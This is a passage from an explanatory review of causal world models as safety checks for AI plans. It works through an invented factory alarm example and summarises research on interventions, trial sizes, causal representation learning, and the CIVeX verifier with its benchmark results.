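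Better effect predictions did not lead to better plans. Resani and Shi started with a world model whose planner succeeded in 94 per cent of block-pushing episodes. When they trained the whole model further on pairs, success fell to 54 per cent with the effect loss and 58 per cent in the control. Adding a small component while leaving the original model unchanged prevented this drop, but over 600 episodes the planner succeeded 87.7 per cent of the time with the component, compared with 87.8 per cent for the original model.

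A causal model also has to represent which variable an action changes first. Resani and Shi tested this on a ring like the one in their timing experiment, with four objects and three irrelevant variables. They again reversed a correlation from training, this time between the action and the irrelevant variables.

A common approach uses a sparse mask, which restricts the action to a single entry point, and relies on training to find the right one. Here, the mask selected an irrelevant variable in every test case. The effect loss alone did not help, because the model could send the action into the wrong variable and then pass its effect on to the right ones. When Resani and Shi also trained the mask on which variable had changed first in the paired runs, it identified the right object in 99.95 per cent of cases. At the same time, they changed a setting that controls how sharply the mask selects,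 so part of the improvement may come from that. On an easier version of the system, the sparse mask already ranked the right object first.

All of this requires a simulator whose state developers can restore exactly. If they pair similar real machines instead, the difference between them is noisy and can also be biased.

### Finding which parts of a system affect each other

Agents built on language models often act through several modules, such as one tool that takes payments and another that arranges deliveries. An agent may learn from records that a delivery usually follows a payment update, yet wrongly predict what will happen if it changes the payment itself. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, calculate the cost of this mistake. For the best possible predictor trained on observational records, the expected squared error after an intervention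 is

unavoidable error + (true average after the intervention − model's prediction)²

More records of the same kind do not reduce the second term. In the plant, after a plan silences every alarm, the unavoidable error is 0.105 × 0.895, or 0.094, because nobody can predict which machines will have accidents. The checking model's confounded prediction of 4.5 per cent adds only 0.0037, or about 4 per cent. A reviewer who looked only at average squared error might overlook this extra error, although it is enough to make the check approve the plan.

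The added error can also be large. When Song and Cai raised the strength of a hidden common cause from 0 to 1 in a simulated system, the observational model's squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed at about 0.040.

Their method, CausalCompose, builds a causal graph by recording an action in one module and looking for a response in another. Let q be the probability that the intended intervention takes place in a given trial and r the probability that the method detects its effect. The method keeps an edge, meaning an arrow between two modules, after a single detection. If there are E true edges and at least N independent trials of each, then:

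P(at least one true edge is missing) ≤ E × e^(−Nqr)

To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(E/δ) / (qr)

For 20 edges, a 5 per cent chance of failure, an intervention probability of 0.5 and a detection probability of 0.8, this gives ln(400)/0.4, or 14.98, so developers need 15 trials per edge. They need many more when the effect is rare. If the response is an accident that follows only one intervention in 20, r is 0.05 and they need 240 trials per edge.

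The bound covers only missed edges. Suppose a coincidence looks like a response in 1 per cent of trials on two unconnected modules. The probability that the method has added a false edge between them is then 14 per cent after 15 trials and 63 per cent after 100. More testing therefore finds more true edges but also adds more false ones. With 30 trials, requiring at least three detections per edge would keep the chance of missing any of the 20 true edges below 0.1 per cent and cut the expected number of false edges among 100 unconnected pairs from 26 to about 0.3.

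CausalCompose also treats an agent's ordinary actions as if they were interventions. It checks that the response has a consistent direction and delay, but a hidden common cause can also produce a consistent pattern. For example, if an agent requests a delivery only when the customer seems reliable, deliveries and successful payments will go together no matter how many deliveries the agent requests. The trials in the formula should therefore use actions chosen at random, or at least for reasons that are in the records.

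Song and Cai tested the method on 134 household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and on customer service for a shop and an airline (τ-bench). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Method | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Model of recorded sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal graph supplied | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

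CausalCompose did best on all three, but a better graph can't explain its lead over the agents that received the true one. It also checks each proposed action for missing prerequisites and revises it if necessary. The way an agent receives information matters too. In a separate τ-bench comparison, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45 to 75 per cent, although the agents had the true graph in both cases. Song and Cai give no confidence intervals for these results and describe such comparisons as diagnostic. The results suggest that causal information can help agents finish tasks, but they do not measure how well a checking model would predict harm.

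### How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose the plant's developers want to show by experiment alone that a plan's rate of harm is below the limit of 5 per cent. In each trial, they pick a machine at random, apply the plan to it and watch it for a month. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials would be 0.95^n. That chance first falls below 5 per cent at n = 59, so 59 harm-free trials show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the limit.

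The plan to silence every alarm, with a true accident rate of 10.5 per cent, would pass this test with a probability of 0.895^59, or about 0.1 per cent. The test would also often fail good plans. The plan to maintain every machine, with an accident rate of 1 per cent, would pass only about 55 per cent of the time, because a single accident is enough to fail it.

Developers can make the test fairer by allowing a few cases of harm and running more trials:

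| Cases of harm allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a plan with 1% harm passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

They have to choose a row before they start. If they begin with 59 trials and move down a row whenever an accident occurs, a plan at the limit gets several chances to pass, so the confidence falls below 95 per cent.

The developers also have to decide how many trials to run at once. If they test one machine at a time and reject a plan at its first accident, the plan to silence alarms will usually fail early, after about ten trials on average. A plan that passes would take almost five years to test, though. Testing 59 machines together takes a month, but the developers should expect about six accidents from the plan to silence alarms.

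The choice of machines matters as much as their number. Out of caution, the developers might run the trial only on well-maintained machines. Silencing the alarm on such a machine leads to harm 1 per cent of the time, so the dangerous plan would pass 55 per cent of the time. The trial's result would again reflect good maintenance as well as the effect of silencing the alarm.

### Harms too rare or too grave to test

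To show with 95 per cent confidence that a plan's rate of harm is below a given limit, the developers need roughly three divided by that limit in harm-free trials. For a limit of one in 10,000 machine-months, they need 29,956 trials, which would occupy all 2,000 machines for 15 months. For a limit of one in a million, they would need about three million trials, which would take 125 years.

Causal knowledge can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a plan can cause harm only during a power cut, and power cuts affect one machine-month in 1,000. Harm then occurs in fewer than one machine-month in 10,000 if it follows fewer than 10 per cent of power cuts. The developers could establish this with 29 harm-free trials in which they cut the power on purpose. The calculation assumes that the plan cannot cause harm in any other way and that a staged power cut has the same effects as a real one.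 If real cuts usually come with storms that flood the workshop floor, the staged cuts would omit the flooding. The test would then wrongly treat a deliberate power cut as equivalent to a naturally occurring one, which is the kind of error it was meant to find.

For the worst harms, such as the release of a pathogen, even one failed trial is unacceptable, but developers can still test an earlier step in the causal chain. In the version of the plant where technicians visit three-quarters of the machines with sounding alarms and a quarter of those with quiet ones, developers could count visits instead of accidents and keep operators away throughout the trial. If they silenced 20 of 40 sounding alarms at random, they would expect about 5 visits to the silenced machines and 15 to the others, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

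This trial shows that silencing alarms reduces visits, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the missing visits would have prevented. That number has to come from records, engineering knowledge or a simulator. As in front-door adjustment, the alarms must also affect accidents only through visits.

### When a simulated effect carries over

Randomising an action inside a simulator measures its effect in that simulator. Suppose the designers left out the technicians who respond to alarms, so that a simulated machine is equally dangerous whether or not its alarm sounds. A million randomised runs would then show, very precisely, that silencing alarms does no harm. That estimate would be free of confounding, but it would describe the simulator rather than the real machines.

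An effect is *transportable* if developers can calculate its value in a new setting from experiments in the old one and observations in the new. To do this, they need to know which mechanisms the two settings share. In the plant, silencing the alarm leads to harm at 1 per cent of well-maintained machines and 20 per cent of neglected ones. If another plant has the same kinds of machine and the same operating practices but a different share of neglected machines, then:

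P_new(harm | do(quiet)) = Σ P(harm | do(quiet), m) × P_new(m)

The sum runs over the maintenance conditions m. If 80 per cent of the new plant's machines are well maintained, its rate of harm is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%, or 4.8 per cent. The plan would just meet the 5 per cent limit there, although it fails in the original plant, where the rate is 10.5 per cent. A trial or simulation should report the effect for each condition separately, because the new plant's rate can be calculated from those effects but not from the average alone. If the new plant's machines are also older, even the separate effects may be wrong there.

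Developers can look for mechanisms missing from a simulator by trying a safer action whose effect depends on them. For example, instead of silencing alarms, they could make some quiet alarms sound on real machines. In the version of the plant with recorded visits, the share of machines that technicians visit would rise from a quarter to three-quarters. If the simulator predicted no change, the developers would know that it leaves out the technicians.

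Ghosh tested how well learning carried over between simulated environments by running trained models in altered layouts without further training. On three layouts that rearranged the space, the median error was 1.9 times the model's error in its original layout when σ was 0.01, and 5.3 times when σ was 0.99. With more random exploration (higher σ), the models had learned more about places in the original layout, which helped little once those places moved. Because these figures are ratios, part of the increase from 1.9 to 5.3 may come from smaller errors in the original layout.

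Changing a rule of movement while keeping the layout left the error at about 1.0 times the original. Ghosh concludes that unfamiliar positions, not a fragile model of movement, caused the large errors. But a model without further training has no information about the new rule, so the rule probably made little difference in most of the situations tested. This result does not show that a checking model could cope with a change to a mechanism that matters for safety.

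The robot-finger experiments by Resani and Shi are more encouraging, since the effect loss still helped when the block was heavier than any in training. However, the improvement is relative to another model in the same simulator, and neither study compared its predictions with a physical system. Ghosh adds that users can't determine from the model alone whether its predictions carry over to a new environment. They have to rely on what they know about the two environments, or on trials in the new one.

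## What a causal world model must contain

A checking model can't predict consequences that pass through something it doesn't represent, such as a plant's technicians. To predict what a plan will do, it needs the right variables, and it must keep each sensor reading separate from the state it measures. It also needs the right arrows between variables, including arrows from possible hidden common causes. It must represent which mechanism each action replaces, what else the action changes, and which mechanisms stay unchanged.

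### What goes wrong when something is missing

In each row of this table, a checking model for the plant with 2,000 machines lacks one item of this knowledge and passes a plan whose chance of harm exceeds the plant's 5 per cent limit.

| Missing knowledge | Plan | Predicted harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance is a variable | Silence every alarm | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| A sensor reading differs from the machine's condition | Pad every vibration sensor | 1% | 6.5% |
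| The alarm influences harm | Maintain 500 neglected machines and silence every alarm | 3.75% | 5.75% |
| The "clear" command only switches off the alarm | Clear every alarm | 1% | 10.5% |
| Maintenance crews leave the guards off | Maintain every machine | 1% | 6% |
| Technicians can't answer every alarm | Maintain 200 neglected machines and make every alarm sound | 4.6% | 6.8% |

A causal world model needs variables for whatever the plan changes, for the harm, and for anything that influences both the indicator and the harm. It can leave out irrelevant details, such as the colour of the machines. The original checking model, in the first row of the table, represents only alarms and harm.

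In the second row, the developers have added a sensor that reliably shows each machine's condition, but the model uses one variable for both the reading and the condition. The two never differ in the log, so the model predicts the logged data as well as a correct model would. But it represents padding a sensor and repairing a machine as the same change, so it predicts the 1 per cent rate of well-maintained machines for a machine whose sensor has been padded. A correct model has an arrow from the condition to the reading, and padding replaces only the mechanism that produces the reading. The model also needs separate variables for the maintenance log and the maintenance itself, because a technician can tick the box without servicing the machine.

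The third model has the right variables but no arrow from the alarm to harm. In this model, harm depends only on maintenance, at a rate of 12 per cent for neglected machines and 1 per cent for the rest. If the plant maintains 500 of the neglected machines, the model predicts 75 cases of harm, whether or not the alarms are silenced. But neglected machines with silenced alarms actually cause harm 20 per cent of the time, so silencing the alarms raises the total to 115.

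The log would be enough to find that mistake, because it shows different rates of harm for neglected machines with quiet and sounding alarms, but it would not reveal an arrow that points the wrong way. Suppose a model has an arrow from the alarm to maintenance, as if quiet alarms made people look after their machines. With suitable probabilities, this model reproduces every number in the log. Yet it predicts that 9 in 11 machines will be well maintained once somebody silences all the alarms, so it passes the plan at 4.5 per cent. An engineer can correct the arrow using facts that are not in the log, such as that the alarm responds to wear.

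The graph should also mark any two variables that may have a hidden common cause. A model that contains only the alarm and harm, without this mark, puts the chance of harm at 4.5 per cent if every alarm is silenced, so the plan to silence them passes. Once the mark is added, the log can only place that chance between 2.45 and 47.45 per cent, which is not enough to pass the plan.

The fourth row concerns what an action does. Suppose technicians enter a "clear" command after each repair, so the machines with cleared alarms in the log are in working order. A model might then represent the command as replacing the maintenance mechanism, although it only switches off the alarm.

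Actions can also have side effects. In the fifth row, crews remove each machine's guard to reach the worn parts, and the schedule leaves no time to put it back. If well-maintained machines without guards cause harm 6 per cent of the time, the plan fails. The model correctly represents the effect of maintenance but not that the plan also sets a second variable, whether the guard is on.

The do-operator leaves every other mechanism unchanged, but a real plan may not. In the version of the plant with recorded visits, technicians visit 950 machines a month. If all 2,000 alarms sound, they would need 1,500 visits to keep reaching three-quarters of the machines with sounding alarms. If they can still make only 950, neglected machines will cause harm 15.5 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 10 per cent. Maintaining the 200 machines without touching the alarms would have given an overall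 harm rate of 5.4 per cent, so the extra alarms make the plan worse.

Developers may not know whether a mechanism will hold. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how a planner can account for this uncertainty. The planner represents each possible change in the environment as an intervention on the causal model, then keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and the changes that may have occurred. In the last row, if the developers think there is a 20 per cent chance that the technicians can't keep up, the predicted harm is 0.8 × 4.6% + 0.2 × 6.8%, or 5.04 per cent, and the plan narrowly fails.

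### Matching real actions to interventions

A causal model defines interventions on its own variables, but it makes no prediction about a real plant until someone specifies which real action corresponds to which intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that a model can be reconciled with any experimental result if this correspondence is left vague.

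The model with the reversed arrow predicts that 9 in 11 machines will be well maintained after somebody silences every alarm. Suppose reviewers silence the alarms and find that only half the machines are well maintained. A defender of the model could reply that the reviewers must have changed the maintenance too, so they didn't perform the intervention that the model describes. If people accept an action as the intended intervention only when the result matches the model, no experiment can refute a model that fits the records.

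Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity follows from four rules that each seem reasonable:

- If an action has the same result as an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
- One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates dependencies absent from the graph doesn't count as an intervention.

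To make a model testable, its developers have to give up at least one of these rules. For example, they could count only *perfect* interventions, which completely disconnect a variable from its causes. A result that no perfect intervention in the model could produce would then refute it. In the plant, reviewers could write down before the test that flipping the switch silences the alarm and changes nothing else. They could still be wrong about the switch, but they couldn't change their description of the action afterward to make the model fit the result.

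Some interventions are ambiguous because the variable combines several others. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use total cholesterol as an example. Suppose researchers find from records that high total cholesterol causes heart disease, and recommend diets that lower it. The total is made up of LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease in the example, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. These are the invented risks:

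| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Given how common each type is in the example, 48 per cent of the population have heart disease, compared with 61 per cent of people with medium total cholesterol. If a treatment sets everybody's total to medium, the risk could be 10 or 80 per cent, depending on which type of cholesterol it leaves high. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect on the risk of heart disease.

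Spirtes and Scheines suggest that an honest reply would give the whole range or say "can't tell". One could also assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching the medium level of total cholesterol. A single number would be misleading, and a randomised trial would produce one. A trial of a drug that leaves HDL high and LDL low would correctly find a 10 per cent risk for that drug. But doctors could not tell from its results that another drug could bring total cholesterol to the same level and leave patients with an 80 per cent risk.

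Setting an aggregate has a definite effect if only the total matters. In a second version of the example, people with medium cholesterol have a 30 per cent risk of heart disease whichever type is high, so how they reach that level doesn't affect this risk. It could still affect their risk of another disease that depends on HDL alone.

The share of quiet alarms in the plant is an aggregate of this kind. A planner could bring it to 88 per cent by silencing alarms, which leads to a harm rate of 9.4 per cent, or by maintaining machines, which leads to a rate of 1.3 per cent. P(harm | do(88 per cent quiet)) therefore has no single value. A checking model must represent which machines the plan will change and how, because the indicator's final level is not enough to predict the harm.

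### A planner that rejects unsafe actions

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested whether causal structure helps a planner avoid harm. The planner works much like the plant's check. It simulates each candidate action over three steps and rejects any with an unsafe predicted outcome. It then picks the remaining action that best serves its goal, or defers the decision if none are left.

The tests used seven random artificial systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each variable's next value depended on the current values of its causes, plus noise. In each system, the safety limit applied to the variable with the most direct and indirect causes, so the planner had to predict indirect effects. The planner went through 300 episodes per system, each with six candidate actions. In a quarter of the episodes, no action was safe and the right choice was to defer.

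Madapathi compared the planners with two references. An "oracle" used the true equations of the system, but started from the same noisy measurements as the other planners. It broke the safety limit in 3.7 to 16 per cent of episodes, depending on the system. A planner with no model, which assumed that actions change nothing, broke it in 27 to 39 per cent. The score for every other planner is its excess violations:

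(planner's rate − oracle's rate) / (no-model rate − oracle's rate)

The oracle scores 0 and the planner with no model scores 1. On one system, the rate was 3.7 per cent for the oracle, 37.7 per cent with no model and 7.6 per cent for the causal model, which gives the causal model a score of 0.11.

The causal model has a small neural network for each observed variable and learns which other variables influence that variable. When an action sets a variable, it replaces that variable's mechanism. Madapathi compared this model with three ordinary neural network models that treat the action as one more input. Madapathi also tested each ordinary model with a *do-wrapper*, a rule outside the model that writes the action's value into the variable it sets. The model then predicts what follows. The table gives average scores, where lower is safer, for actions that set one variable, as in training,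 and for actions that set two at once, which never occurred in training.

| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Same, true graph supplied | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Best ordinary model with do-wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Best ordinary model without it | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
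| Causal, learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, and the causal model was safer than the best ordinary model in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The evidence is stronger for the unfamiliar two-variable actions, where the causal model scored 0.18 against 0.28 and was safer in 13 of 15. This fits the reason for using separate mechanisms, which a model can learn one at a time and then combine. The plan to maintain some machines and silence every alarm is similar, because a log might contain each action but never both together.

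On the larger systems, the causal model scored 0.41 against 0.53 for one-variable actions. But there were only two such systems, and the causal model was safer than its closest competitor in four of six paired runs. The average difference between them was about as large as its standard error, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

Causal structure improved predictions more consistently than it improved safety. The causal model had a lower prediction error than the ordinary models in all 396 paired comparisons, and it recovered the true graph exactly in all 15 runs with 10 variables. But a correct causal graph doesn't make a planner safe by itself. On the 10-variable systems, about a quarter of the gap between the oracle and the no-model planner remained even with the true graph. Madapathi attributes the remaining errors to noisy measurements, which affect both the learned mechanisms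 and the starting point of each simulation.

Much of the ordinary models' disadvantage came from how they handled actions. With 10 variables and one-variable actions, the do-wrapper lowered one model's excess violations from 0.49 to 0.38 and another's from 0.45 to 0.36. On the larger systems, it lowered every ordinary model's score by 0.15 to 0.25. Developers who know which variable an action sets can make this correction without building a causal model. But when Madapathi removed the explicit do-operator from the causal model and let it learn what actions do, its score hardly changed, from 0.25 to 0.26.

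The same causal design did worse than any ordinary model when it had to learn its own latent variables, scoring 0.68 on the smaller systems. For example, it applied an action on the third observed variable to its third latent variable, but nothing in its training made the two correspond. Its one-step predictions were nearly as good as those of the ordinary models, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The do-wrapper, which applies the action to the observed variable instead, halved the score to 0.34.

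Learned variables sometimes worked. One version kept all its possible arrows and was trained on pairs of outcomes that shared noise. It scored 0.20, the lowest of any model for one-variable actions on the smaller systems.

These results replace those in an earlier version of the paper, which reported that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a transformer. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding two faults. The model had learned an empty graph in every run, and the earlier version had presented the graph's eight errors as a sign of precise learning. Those errors were the eight arrows in the true graph, all of which the model had missed.

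The original test was also too easy in one respect, because each action set the safety variable or the goal variable directly and a model didn't have to predict indirect effects. It was unfair in another, because the unsafe values lay outside the training range. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6 to 2 per cent. The transformer had failed to extrapolate to larger values, which is a different fault from misunderstanding interventions.

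The new experiments don't test for hidden confounding. At each training step, the program had a 50 per cent chance of setting a randomly chosen variable to a random value. Hidden causes therefore could not influence the choice of action, and the models received noisy measurements of every variable. The study shows what structure adds when the data are already sound, but not that the same model would predict correctly if it learned from a plant's log, where technicians choose their actions for unrecorded reasons.

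The systems also suited the causal model because they had the form it assumes. Madapathi didn't test it on images, systems with unmeasured variables, or language models.

### Learning the variables from raw data

A checker that monitors a plant through cameras has no ready-made variables for maintenance or alarms. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover such variables, and the causal arrows between them, from raw data such as images. Its theorems state which data would be enough to determine both.

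*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that data from interventions, without more direct supervision, can at most determine the variables and their graph up to relabelling and a change of scale for each variable. In the plant, the method might find a hidden quantity that affects both the alarm and harm, but an engineer would still have to recognise it as maintenance and work out which values mean "neglected". Until then, the checker can't identify which of its variables a plan to maintain machines would set.

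The theorems also require many interventions. The same paper proves that, for two hidden variables and under some technical assumptions, data from normal conditions and from one perfect intervention on each variable are enough. The learner doesn't need to know which dataset belongs to which variable. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) covers any number of variables and does not restrict the form of the causal model or how the variables produce the raw data, but it requires two perfect interventions on each variable.

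*Causal Component Analysis* (2023) studies the easier problem in which the causal graph is already known. One perfect intervention on each variable, together with data from normal conditions, is then enough to recover the variables up to scale. The paper also proves that one fewer intervention is not enough, either in this problem or in nonlinear causal representation learning in general.

The type of intervention also matters. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) explains that if each intervention fixes a variable at a single value, several values per variable may be necessary, because one value only constrains the answer locally. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) gives results for *soft* interventions, which change a mechanism without disconnecting the variable from its causes, and tests a method on genetic data. But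 it notes that intervening on every hidden variable may be impossible, especially with confounding.

Changing several variables at once can reduce the number of interventions needed. When the raw data are a linear mixture of the hidden variables, an earlier result showed that about 2 log₂ n well-chosen interventions are enough for n variables, or 14 for 100 variables, if each intervention fixes its variables at set values. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) shows that this many may not be enough if the interventions set variables to random values instead. It gives an example of two different causal models, each with two hidden variables, that produce the same data under both interventions.

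An ordinary log from the plant meets none of these requirements. To recover maintenance, alarms and visits from camera images, the developers would need periods when somebody deliberately changed each one. If they can randomise the alarms, they can also directly measure the effect of silencing them. The learned variables would be more useful for later plans that combine actions in new ways.

### Whether a capable agent must have a causal model

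A good enough AI system may learn the causal structure without anybody supplying it. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. For a perfectly optimal agent, the reconstruction is exact. The intuition, according to the Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, is that to do well whatever changes, the agent has to take account of the direct causes of its success, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

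The proof works by finding where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent decides whether to insure a machine for a month, at a premium of 10 per cent of the payout. It should accept if the chance of harm is below 10 per cent. An observer tells the agent that, with probability q, somebody has neglected the machine and silenced its alarm, and that otherwise somebody has maintained it. The chance of harm is then 20% × q + 1% × (1 − q), which reaches 10 per cent when q is about 0.47. An observer who knows the 1 per cent figure and sees the agent start to refuse at that value of q can calculate the 20 per cent figure. Richens and Everitt show that enough questions of this sort reveal the probabilities and arrows for every variable that influences the agent's success.

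The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well under changes to every variable in the environment, including hidden common causes, and under random mixtures of these changes.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its success. This is true of an insurer but not of a plant manager.
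- The result holds for almost all environments, which excludes finely balanced cases where a variable makes no difference to the agent's average success.

If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can make nearly optimal decisions under such changes.

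Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot in a factory. The original theorem also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, whereas Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to work this out from experience. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and a nearly optimal agent is likely to reach that state, then the agent's memory must distinguish the two environments. This doesn't mean that the memory contains a full model of either one. Recovering the effects of individual actions from it requires further assumptions about what can be predicted from the memory.

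Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. They prove that its choices determine an approximate model of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. For a transition with true probability P, the error is then at most

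√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a 20 per cent transition probability is off by at most 6 percentage points. For a 1 per cent probability, the bound is 1.5 points, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore be very capable and still have no useful estimate of how likely a rare accident is. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a world model.

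This result requires less causal knowledge than the one about changing environments. An agent that can predict the next state can plan for many goals without knowing which of two variables in the same state influences the other. It needs that knowledge once somebody intervenes on one of them. The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state, so it doesn't cover a plant with unrecorded maintenance.

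Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could extract world models from capable agents and use them to make AI systems safer. This might eventually help to build checking models. But the theorems don't show that a particular checking model already contains a correct causal model. They assume that the agent does well under the relevant changes, and reviewers still need to find out whether a checking model does. High accuracy on the plant's log is no evidence that it does, because the log contains no such changes.

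The theorems also concern what an observer could in principle calculate from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that their result doesn't establish how the agent uses this information, or whether the agent plans with it at all.

Richens and Everitt add that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. The plant's log doesn't determine one, so by their theorem a checker that learns from the log alone can't be reliable under every change to the plant.

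## Approving, rejecting, testing or withholding judgement on a plan

The plant's original checking model can only pass or fail a plan. When its records don't determine the plan's effect, the model still outputs a number, and the plan to silence every alarm passes because of that number. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a check with more options, meant for AI agents that act through software tools, for example by restarting a service or adding an index to a database.

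### The four decisions

Before the agent changes anything, CIVeX goes through these steps:

1. It translates the action into a causal query. The agent states which variable it will set and to what value, which outcome matters, what the action costs and whether somebody can reverse it. The query is the average outcome if the action sets that variable, written E[Y | do(T = t)].
2. It checks whether the query is identifiable under a causal graph that the developers committed to beforehand. Rovai's version tries back-door and front-door adjustment.
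3. If the query is identifiable, it estimates the action's effect from the records and computes a one-sided 95 per cent confidence bound. The true effect should fall below this bound at most 5 per cent of the time.
4. It *executes* the action if the bound reaches a set minimum and the cost is within a limit. Otherwise it *rejects* the action.
5. If the query is not identifiable, it asks for an *experiment*, provided that the action is cheap enough and reversible. Otherwise it *abstains*. After an experiment, it starts again with the new data.

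In Rovai's worked example, an agent proposes adding a database index. The records include query volume and write volume, which influence both the use of indexes and the time saved. After adjusting for these volumes, CIVeX estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85, and executes the action. It also issues a certificate that lists the graph, the assumptions, the adjustment and the data, so that an auditor can repeat the decision. If the graph had marked a hidden common cause, CIVeX would have requested an experiment.

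### The machine-alarm plans

CIVeX tests whether an action does more good than its opposite, but the plant has a fixed limit of 5 per cent on the rate of harm. Making every alarm sound causes 5 percentage points less harm than silencing every alarm, so CIVeX's rule would approve it, although the rate of harm would still be 5.5 per cent, which is above the limit. To apply the plant's limit, reviewers can compute an upper confidence bound on the rate of harm and approve a plan only if the bound is at most 5 per cent.

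Suppose the log records maintenance, and the graph correctly shows it as the only common cause of the alarm and harm. One month's records then lead to these decisions:

| Plan | Estimated harm | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence every alarm | 10.5% | 12.8% | Reject |
| Make every alarm sound | 5.5% | 6.7% | Reject |
| Maintain 300 neglected machines | 4.85% | 5.5% | Reject |
| Maintain every machine | 1% | 1.5% | Execute |

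The third plan would meet the limit, but a month's records can't show this with enough confidence. Maintaining 273 machines would bring the true rate down to 5 per cent, while the check requires 388, a gap that a longer log would narrow. At £100 a machine, the extra 115 cost £11,500.

If the log omits maintenance and the graph marks a hidden common cause, none of these effects is identifiable. The decision then depends on whether the action is reversible, and taking "reversible" literally gives odd results. CIVeX would call for an experiment on silencing alarms, because somebody can flip the switch back, but would abstain on the maintenance plan, because nobody can sensibly reverse a repair. Reviewers should instead ask whether they could undo the worst consequence of the trial. Silencing alarms could lead to an injury, which is irreversible, so they should test that plan only with operators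 kept away.

Engineers may not need the trial. If they know that silencing an alarm never prevents harm, the resulting lower bound of 6.5 per cent is enough to reject the plan. CIVeX's definition of a certificate allows such bounds, but the version that Rovai tested does not compute them.

### The benchmark results

Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 artificial decisions from six kinds of software task. Actions with the same name helped in about half the cases and did damage in the others, so a verifier could not succeed by recognising names. Confounding was moderate in 1,050 cases. In the other 840, Rovai made a hidden common cause strong enough to reverse the correlation, so harmful actions looked helpful and vice versa.

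A false execution is a harmful action that the verifier approves. The table gives false executions as a share of all cases. The score adds points for good executions and correct refusals, and subtracts a smaller amount for missed opportunities.

| Verifier | False executions, moderate | False executions, strong | Accuracy, moderate | Accuracy, strong | Score, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the true effect | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2.76 |
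| CIVeX | 0% | 0% | 79.9% | 84.9% | 2.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 2.3% | 1.0% | 76.2% | 72.2% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning | 0.2% | 0% | 79.7% | 65.2% | 1.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-word answer | 5.7% | 10.2% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 1.57 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 50.3% | 45.5% | 0.99 |
| Policy gate | 0% | 28.3% | 100% | 24.0% | −0.27 |

The policy gate approves an action if the correlation in the records looks favourable enough. Under moderate confounding it matched the oracle and did better than CIVeX. Under strong confounding it approved harmful actions in 28.3 per cent of cases and helpful ones in 6.9 per cent, so about four in five of its approvals were harmful. When Rovai varied the strength of the hidden cause, the gate's false execution rate rose from zero at a strength of 1.0 to 5.1 per cent at 2.0 and 45.6 per cent at 3.5, so a developer who tested it only with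 mild confounding would have missed the problem.

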